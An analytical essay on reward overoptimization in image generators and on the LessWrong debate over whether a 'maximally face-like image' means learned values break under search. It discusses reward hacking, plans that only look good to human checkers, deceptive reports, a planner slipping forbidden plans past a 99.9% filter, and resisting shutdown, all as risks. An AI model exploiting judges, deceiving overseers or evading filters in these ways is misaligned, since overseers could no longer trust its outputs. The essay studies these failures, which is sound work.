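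The formula describes the ideal end of training, and a real run may stop well short of it. DDPO has to generate an exploit before it can reinforce it. If the original model produces an exploit once in a million pictures, the exploit has about a 5% chance of appearing in a sample of 50,000, although training can approach it through a series of less extreme pictures. Methods that follow the gradient of the score do not need to sample an exploit first, which probably helps explain why they exploit errors faster.

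### Penalties and other remedies in practice

The divergence between two diffusion models' distributions of finished pictures is hard to compute. Jena and colleagues instead sum the squared distance between the two models' noise predictions over every denoising step. Up to scaling, this sum is an upper bound on the true divergence, so it also penalizes differences in the denoising path that lead to the same picture.

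Jena and colleagues found the penalty coefficient hard to set. SDXL produced high-quality pictures at a coefficient of 10, but the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1. Testing each value requires a separate training run, which took 32 hours on an H100 GPU. Scaling down the LoRA weights after training mixes the original and trained models without another run. They show that, under mild assumptions, this is equivalent to penalizing changes to the weights.

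They object that both remedies restrain all the denoising steps equally. Early steps decide the composition of a picture and later ones fill in the details, so variety depends mostly on the early steps. Their own method, Annealed Importance Guidance, follows the original model at first and gradually moves to the trained one. In their user study, this improved both variety and quality compared with the trained model alone. The method is well suited to the loss of variety that the lemma describes, but it helps less with a flaw such as the written numbers, because the trained model still controls the late steps.

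Checking for overoptimization requires a measure other than the score being optimized. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed using scoring models that were not training targets. If the target score keeps rising while the others fall, the generator is probably exploiting the target. They also pointed out that there was little statistical evidence for the two standard remedies, stopping early and penalizing divergence. Black and colleagues had cited earlier work suggesting that the penalty may work no better than stopping early.

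Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to give the policy feedback at every denoising step from a second network, which learns to estimate the quality of the partly denoised image. They periodically reset the most active neurons in that network because they found that these neurons overfit to early training data. The resulting images did better on the other scores at a given level of the target score.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, distinguish two failures. In semantic collapse the picture loses its recognizable content or no longer fits the prompt, and in diversity collapse the pictures become too alike. The researchers measured semantic collapse with three models of human preference and diversity collapse with the average visual distance between pictures.

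DRaFT and a similar gradient method, ReFL, reached high aesthetic scores when used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the images became much less varied and matched their prompts much less well. DDPO, which does not use the gradient of the score, did not reach comparable aesthetic scores. A low rate of exploitation can therefore reflect weak optimization, so a fair comparison requires images with the same target score.

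Kang and colleagues' method, SQDF, combines the gradient with a divergence penalty. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a partly denoised picture from a store of earlier samples.
2. Let the policy denoise it by one step.
3. Use a consistency model, a network trained to jump from any noise level to a finished picture, to predict how the picture will turn out.
4. Score the prediction and compute how the policy's single step should change to raise that score.
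5. Subtract a penalty for differing from the original model at this step, and update the weights.

Scoring a prediction avoids a long backward pass through the remaining steps. The method also gives less credit to the early steps, where the predictions are least reliable and the effect on the final picture is small. The store of earlier samples keeps rare, varied pictures in the training. Kang and colleagues report that SQDF reached higher target scores and preserved more variety than existing methods, including versions of DDPO and DRaFT with a divergence penalty.

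SQDF does not reach the density-weighted optimum exactly, because it replaces the average of exp(r/β) over all the final images that a partly denoised image could become with the score of one predicted image. When β is small, the exact average can depend almost entirely on a few rare, very high-scoring images. The single prediction mostly leaves these out, so training may be slower to find rare exploits.

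Most of the evidence for these remedies relies on other scoring models to detect exploitation, and those models can share the target's errors. HPSv2 and PickScore, two of the preference models in these studies, are both built on the same version of CLIP. An image that exploits an error in one may therefore raise both scores without being any better.

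## The dispute over the most face-like image

In 2022 a disagreement about computer-generated faces brought the problem of searching hard against a learned score into arguments about AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, so a powerful AI whose goals matched human ones except for a single missing item, such as boredom, might fill the future with endless repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose does not look human, yet image generators do not leave out noses. She almost never saw a malformed face on a website that displays generated ones, though one was made of neon green goo. Someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but systems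 that learn from many examples tend to make smaller errors, and the fragility argument shows little about those. Grace thought that if an AI learned her values as well as it learns faces, it might plausibly carry them out better than she does.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". When someone asked what this meant, Soares agreed that AIs can work out what a face is, but said that the most face-like thing one can get out of them does not look much like a human face.

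Much of the argument that followed on the forum LessWrong was about what "most face-like" should mean. The candidates were the generator's most probable output, the image a judge scores highest, and a sample from the images a judge accepts.

### The most probable code

The commenter cfoster0 found Soares's phrase confused and proposed a testable reading, in which it refers to the image a face generator produces from the latent code with the highest probability density. If the codes follow a bell curve, that code is all zeros. StyleGAN2-ADA, which is in the same family as the generator behind the website, produced an ordinary face from it.

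The all-zero code is not a typical sample, though, because random codes, like the noise vectors of a diffusion model, almost never fall near zero. The most probable code also doesn't necessarily produce the most probable image. If the generator turns a large region of codes into nearly the same image, that image is common even though no single code in the region is especially probable.

The experiment shows that this generator behaves well at one unusual point, the centre of its code space, which is mild evidence in favour of learned generators. It has little bearing on Soares's worry, because nothing in the experiment maximizes a score. cfoster0 suggested that the same trick works for diffusion models, but the picture came from StyleGAN, and denoisers are not trained on starting noise of length zero.

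### The highest score

leogao, another commenter, replied that a person who wants a really good essay does not care which essay is most probable. The most probable text may be a single word, or, after a correction for length, the same word over and over. What matters is the essay that maximizes whatever function judges essays. A face generator only has to imitate a distribution, whereas a function that rates outcomes has to stay accurate while a search looks for its highest value. leogao considered the second task far harder, and thought that success at the first was therefore poor evidence about it.

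On this reading, the experiments on classifiers mostly support Soares. The closest to a direct test is Bladon and Bent's search for images that score highly on a model of the brain's face area. It found facial features, but the highest-scoring image was not always the most face-like. Ege Erdil, a forecaster who discussed Grace's essay in a recorded conversation with Ronny Fernandez, gave an example from biology. Researchers can train a network to predict a property of proteins, but searching for the protein with the highest predicted value returns garbage.

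Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, state the condition under which Grace would be right. Let U be the true value of an outcome and U′ the learned version, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. Let x* be the truly best outcome and x′ the one that U′ ranks highest. Then

U(x′) ≥ U′(x′) − ε ≥ U′(x*) − ε ≥ U(x*) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because x′ has the highest learned score. A search that maximizes U′ therefore loses at most 2ε, however extensive it is.

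The limit on error has to hold for every outcome, not just on average. Suppose true values run from 0 to 10, and U′ is exact except on one outcome in a billion, where it gives a worthless outcome a score of 100. Its average error is one ten-millionth of a point, but a thorough search still picks a worthless outcome every time. Jenner and Treutlein worry about this kind of error, where the learned function is nearly perfect in situations people easily understand and wrong elsewhere.

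Grace's faces are evidence about the model's average performance. Erdil guessed that one or two in a million would look very unrealistic, which hardly matters for a website, since a bad face does no harm and the developers can correct the model afterwards. But Erdil objected that no average-case guarantee limits the damage when a single mistake can be catastrophic. Erdil was less worried about AI than Grace, but thought her argument did not support the conclusion. Fernandez replied that someone who had expected most runs of a superintelligence to go wrong would be greatly relieved if only one in a million did.

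Even inside the data distribution, a network that is accurate on average can still misclassify some inputs. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Davis, 2024) recounts an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues in which a network had to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million random samples. But its decision boundary was an ellipsoid that poked through the spheres in most directions, so it misclassified some points lying exactly on a sphere, though random sampling would practically never find them.

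### Sampling from what the judge accepts

jacob_cannell, Grace's most persistent defender in the thread, objected that modern generators do not maximize "faceness" at all. DeepDream did something of the kind, and it worked badly. A diffusion model that makes pictures to order combines a model of what images are like with a second model, a discriminator, that recognizes the requested content. jacob_cannell suggested that a future AI could plan in the same way, by sampling realistic courses of events that a learned judge recognizes as good. A stronger generator would make the plans more realistic, and a stronger discriminator would aim them better.

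In its pure form, this proposal limits the search. Keeping only the images that the judge accepts as faces multiplies the probability of each image x by p(face | x) / p(face), by Bayes' rule, as in the Plug and Play method. Since p(face | x) cannot exceed 1, no image can become more than 1/p(face) times as probable as it was before. If a tenth of all images show faces, the limit is a factor of ten. Using more computation to draw more accurate samples does not change this limit.

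Developers often strengthen the discriminator's influence, which is roughly equivalent to raising p(face | x) to a power s. Suppose the discriminator gives probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90 to two pictures that any person would call a face. With s = 1, it favours the first by a factor of 1.1. With s = 100, the factor is about 13,800, and meaningless differences begin to steer the search. jacob_cannell acknowledged that a heavy weight gives bizarre images, but regarded it as a bad setting that nobody has to choose. Searching the starting noise for a high score also removes the limit. In one example, samples from a frozen diffusion model left the ring of their training data.

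leogao's answer was that the prior buys safety by giving up quality for typicality. The bargain is a good one for faces, because faces are already common among photographs. A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that one ordinary plan in a million is worthless but certain to fool the judge, and that the judge accepts every plan that really works and rejects all others. The table gives the share of accepted plans that are worthless.

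| Plans that really work, among ordinary plans | Worthless share of accepted plans |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Every row has the same judge with the same flaw. Pure conditioning is safe when people ask for something the generator often produces anyway, and it fails when success is rarer than the judge's mistakes. Faces belong in the top row, and an AI that people want for unsolved problems would be much further down.

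Other commenters, including David Johnston and Xodarap, also disagreed with the pessimists. One objection was that a system that turns noise into plans judged good should be compared with one that turns noise into faces judged realistic. The face system does not break under competitive pressure, so on this view there is no clear reason the planning system should. This is a fair correction to the claim that face generators involve no judge. But when a StyleGAN is trained, the judge keeps learning alongside the generator, and the result depends on that.

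Another objection was that it would be extraordinary if every increase in regularization, the pull toward typical outputs, made performance worse. This is a valid objection to the strong form of leogao's claim. When the score has errors, some pull toward the prior improves the real quality of the result, as the penalty on improbable noise did for the pictures that Tang and colleagues optimized. But leogao needs only the weaker claim that past some point more typicality lowers quality, which is hard to dispute.

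### A generator that has never seen a face

leogao also made a prediction. Train a diffusion model on all kinds of images except those containing faces, then use a face classifier to steer it toward faces. Getting good ones that are not weird or nightmarish would be "really fiddly or impossible". The comment reports no experiment, but the test is practical.

An experimenter would train two diffusion models on equally large image collections, one with faces and one without. The second collection would have to exclude statues, masks, cartoons and probably animals, or the model would learn faces from those. One face classifier, trained on ordinary photographs, would steer both models at a range of strengths. People who did not know which model had made a picture would rate how natural the face looked, and a separate face detector would check whether pictures with high classifier scores contained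 faces. The experimenter should compare pictures with equal classifier scores, because a weak search could make either model seem not to add faces of its own.

High scores on strange pictures would support leogao. If the model trained without faces produced neither faces nor high scores, the prior would have kept the search within its training data, which is safe but useless for finding the most face-like image. Convincing faces would mean that a prior can produce images well outside its training data and still protect against strange pictures. The experimenter should repeat the test with another category left out of the training data, such as bicycles, because people notice small errors in faces that they would overlook in other objects.

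Earlier results are mixed. A generator trained on ImageNet's objects could draw ballrooms and jail cells for a scene classifier, and Black and colleagues' trained model could draw a dolphin riding a bike, which the original model never had. Both are new arrangements of familiar parts. A face may be harder to assemble from parts found elsewhere, and the ImageNet generator drew faces poorly even though its training photographs included people. I would guess that producing a face is more likely to be difficult than impossible, but the existing cases do not settle it.

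### When the judge stops learning

DaemonicSigil read Soares as asking for the image that the discriminator scores highest, and expected it to look at least as strange as a DeepDream picture. DaemonicSigil also predicted that if developers stopped training the discriminator but kept training the generator, the generator would start producing strange, inhuman images. The comment compared this to reinforcement learning in which one network acts and another, the critic, evaluates. Once people stop supplying labels, the critic stops improving, and the acting network can find the critic's errors.

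Image generators trained against fixed scores have since produced results of the kind predicted. Black and colleagues' models, for example, learned to produce static for one score and written numbers for another. Neither score came from a face discriminator, so the precise prediction remains open, but the mechanism is the same.

jacob_cannell asked why anyone would freeze the discriminator, since developers can keep retraining it as the generator improves. Erdil answered that people avoid freezing it precisely because they know the result would be bad, and that this was the point of the example.

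The remedy is easier to apply to faces than to plans. When a face generator produces a new picture, the correct label is already known to be "generated", so the discriminator can learn from it at once. A new plan has no such label, and finding out whether it is good may take years or require carrying it out. jacob_cannell proposed testing AIs in sealed simulations, which would supply labels in advance, though the labels would be only as good as the simulation. LeNet was still vulnerable after 15 rounds of retraining on fooling images, which suggests that even plentiful correct labels may not be enough.

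### Plans that only look good

leogao thought that replacing the learned judge with an army of perfect human labellers would still give a bad result by default, because people can mistake a bad state of the world for a good one. If an AI is to do something very difficult, building a Potemkin village, a convincing façade of success, must be at least as difficult as doing the job, or the search will find the façade first. jacob_cannell asked why the AI would build Potemkin villages unless it had already become deceptive. But if façades get higher ratings than honest attempts, a process that keeps whatever gets the highest rating will keep the façades, even if the AI has no motive to deceive.

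According to Erdil and Fernandez, the main difference between faces and values is how well people can judge the results. People judge pictures of faces almost perfectly, so a picture that looks like a face to everyone has succeeded, but they are far worse at judging whether a plan is good. In Fernandez's example, a diamond is supposed to stay in a room, but a human checking by camera may see a diamond that is no longer there. On this view, Grace's essay moves the difficulty from the complexity of human values to the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Erdil thought fragility still mattered because a powerful search magnifies whatever errors remain.

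A prior offers little help here, because a deceptive text can be entirely ordinary in form. Suppose a language model has learned from thousands of bridge inspection reports, 95% of which end in "passed" and 5% in "failed". It now writes a report on an unsafe bridge, and nothing earlier in the text reveals the defect. The false ending, "passed", is 19 times as probable as the true one. With a weight of 1, a penalty on improbable text would favour the false ending by log 19, or about 2.9 points. A judge who reads the report without visiting the bridge would have no reason to object either.

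### Does a useful policy have to leave the distribution?

leogao argued that a prior strong enough to keep an AI safe would also keep it from doing much good. Most good futures look strange from the present, and an AI that has to stay close to familiar plans cannot do things very different from what people have done before. Erdil made a similar point about a model that only imitates human actions. It could work faster and more cheaply than people, but it would not come up with plans that no human would have thought of, and it would repeat human mistakes.

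Jenner and Treutlein argue that the danger depends on how difficult the objective is. An AI can drive a car from one place to another without finding new ways of doing anything. But a system that reliably achieves something all of humanity has so far failed to achieve has to find a new way to do it, almost by definition. They expect many of these new ways to include acquiring resources or manipulating people.

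The argument conflates the novelty of a whole output with the novelty of its steps. A new proof can consist entirely of ordinary steps, each of which a mathematician would find probable given the last. A policy may therefore produce something new while staying close to its data at every step. But if each of 1,000 steps is only half as probable under the original model as its usual choice, the whole is 2^1,000, or about 10^301, times less probable. A prior that penalizes the improbability of the whole output would treat this as extreme, while one applied to each step separately would barely penalize it. The per-step prior leaves more room for useful work, but also for a harmful plan made of harmless-looking steps.

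jacob_cannell did not accept that a learned prior confines an AI to human ideas. The model could train on its own simulated plans and gradually learn to do new things, and people seem to have little trouble imagining strange futures. That would solve the problem of usefulness by loosening the constraint. After several rounds, "typical" means typical of the AI's own earlier plans, and the human data are only the starting point.

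Erdil also considered quantilizers, policies that pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of what a human might do. This limits drift much as choosing the best of a few finished pictures does. Erdil worried that some dangerous actions are not rare to begin with. For example, a human might well try to build a powerful optimizer.

The dispute also concerned capability. One commenter said that diffusion planning was far worse at finding rare, very valuable plans than tree search, which explores many sequences of moves. But tree search optimizes so hard that it exploits errors in its model of the world. jacob_cannell replied that tree search does not scale as well as planning by a neural network. If both are right, developers will have to choose between tree search, which is better at finding rare plans, and diffusion planning, which stays closer to what it has learned.

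### Can training remove the errors?

All of this matters less if developers can train judges that withstand a search. Davis grants Grace's point about missing noses, and adds that language models follow the usual order of English adjectives although nobody programmed the rule. But a function that is almost always right on natural inputs is still not a safe guide for an enormous search through unnatural ones. In 2018 Yudkowsky predicted that learned functions would keep "weird squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find, and that more computing power alone would not remove them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work, given a large enough network and enough data.

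Davis thinks the evidence since then somewhat favors Christiano. When Aleksander Madry and colleagues attacked a digit classifier they had trained on adversarial examples, small changes no longer had much effect. The changes that did fool it altered the digit itself, for instance by deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4 or a 7.

Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo did the same with photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. They trained classifiers to resist changes of length up to 10, then searched for changes of length up to 30 that would alter the classifiers' answers. Two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart. The changes also altered the answers of people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of length 30 had no effect. The classifiers evidently relied on much the same features as people do.

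I read this result as encouraging about machine judges but not about human ones, because a search against a good enough copy of human judgement finds where human judgement itself fails. Here the change was less than a quarter of the usual distance between two pictures. One commenter in the face thread had expected this, guessing that an image optimized exactly for a person's own face-detecting circuitry would also look "pretty eldritch". Adversarial training has also not removed the errors within a generator's range, since Gibson and colleagues found them for every pair of classes they tried on an adversarially trained ImageNet network.

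A reply to Davis also objected that adversarial training depends on the assumption that a slightly altered photograph keeps its label, which lets the trainer know the right answer without asking anyone. Nobody has a comparable rule for plans or futures, where a small change in the description can change the right answer.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, returned to the subject in a talk in December 2025, speaking for himself. He said that image classifiers process images in an alien way but still classify many unfamiliar pictures reasonably well, and that an AI's values might likewise be imperfect without being catastrophically so. An audience member objected that classifiers only look normal because nobody is searching against them. Carlsmith agreed that intense search is a reason for fear. He said one might expect a request for the maximally cat-like picture to produce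 something weird, but that ChatGPT produces "just a total cat" when asked for one.

The cat example does not refute Soares, because a chatbot samples images that fit the request and does not maximize a cat score. The example does show that a system can respond sensibly to a request for an extreme without carrying out an extreme search. Carlsmith hopes for this kind of behaviour. He would like an AI to refuse certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, the way an honest person refuses to lie. Such a person does not search for the most honest sentence possible, and two people with slightly different ideas of honesty may both be safe to deal with.

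A rule used as a filter avoids the problem of the maximum only if nothing else in the system searches for ways around it. If a filter catches 99.9% of forbidden plans, and a planner pursuing a distant goal proposes 10,000 of them because they serve the goal best, about ten will get through and the planner will choose among those. Carlsmith accepts that this problem arises for AIs that optimize for long-term consequences, and that the filter would then have to block enough of the neighbouring plans too, but he is not convinced that this is so hard.
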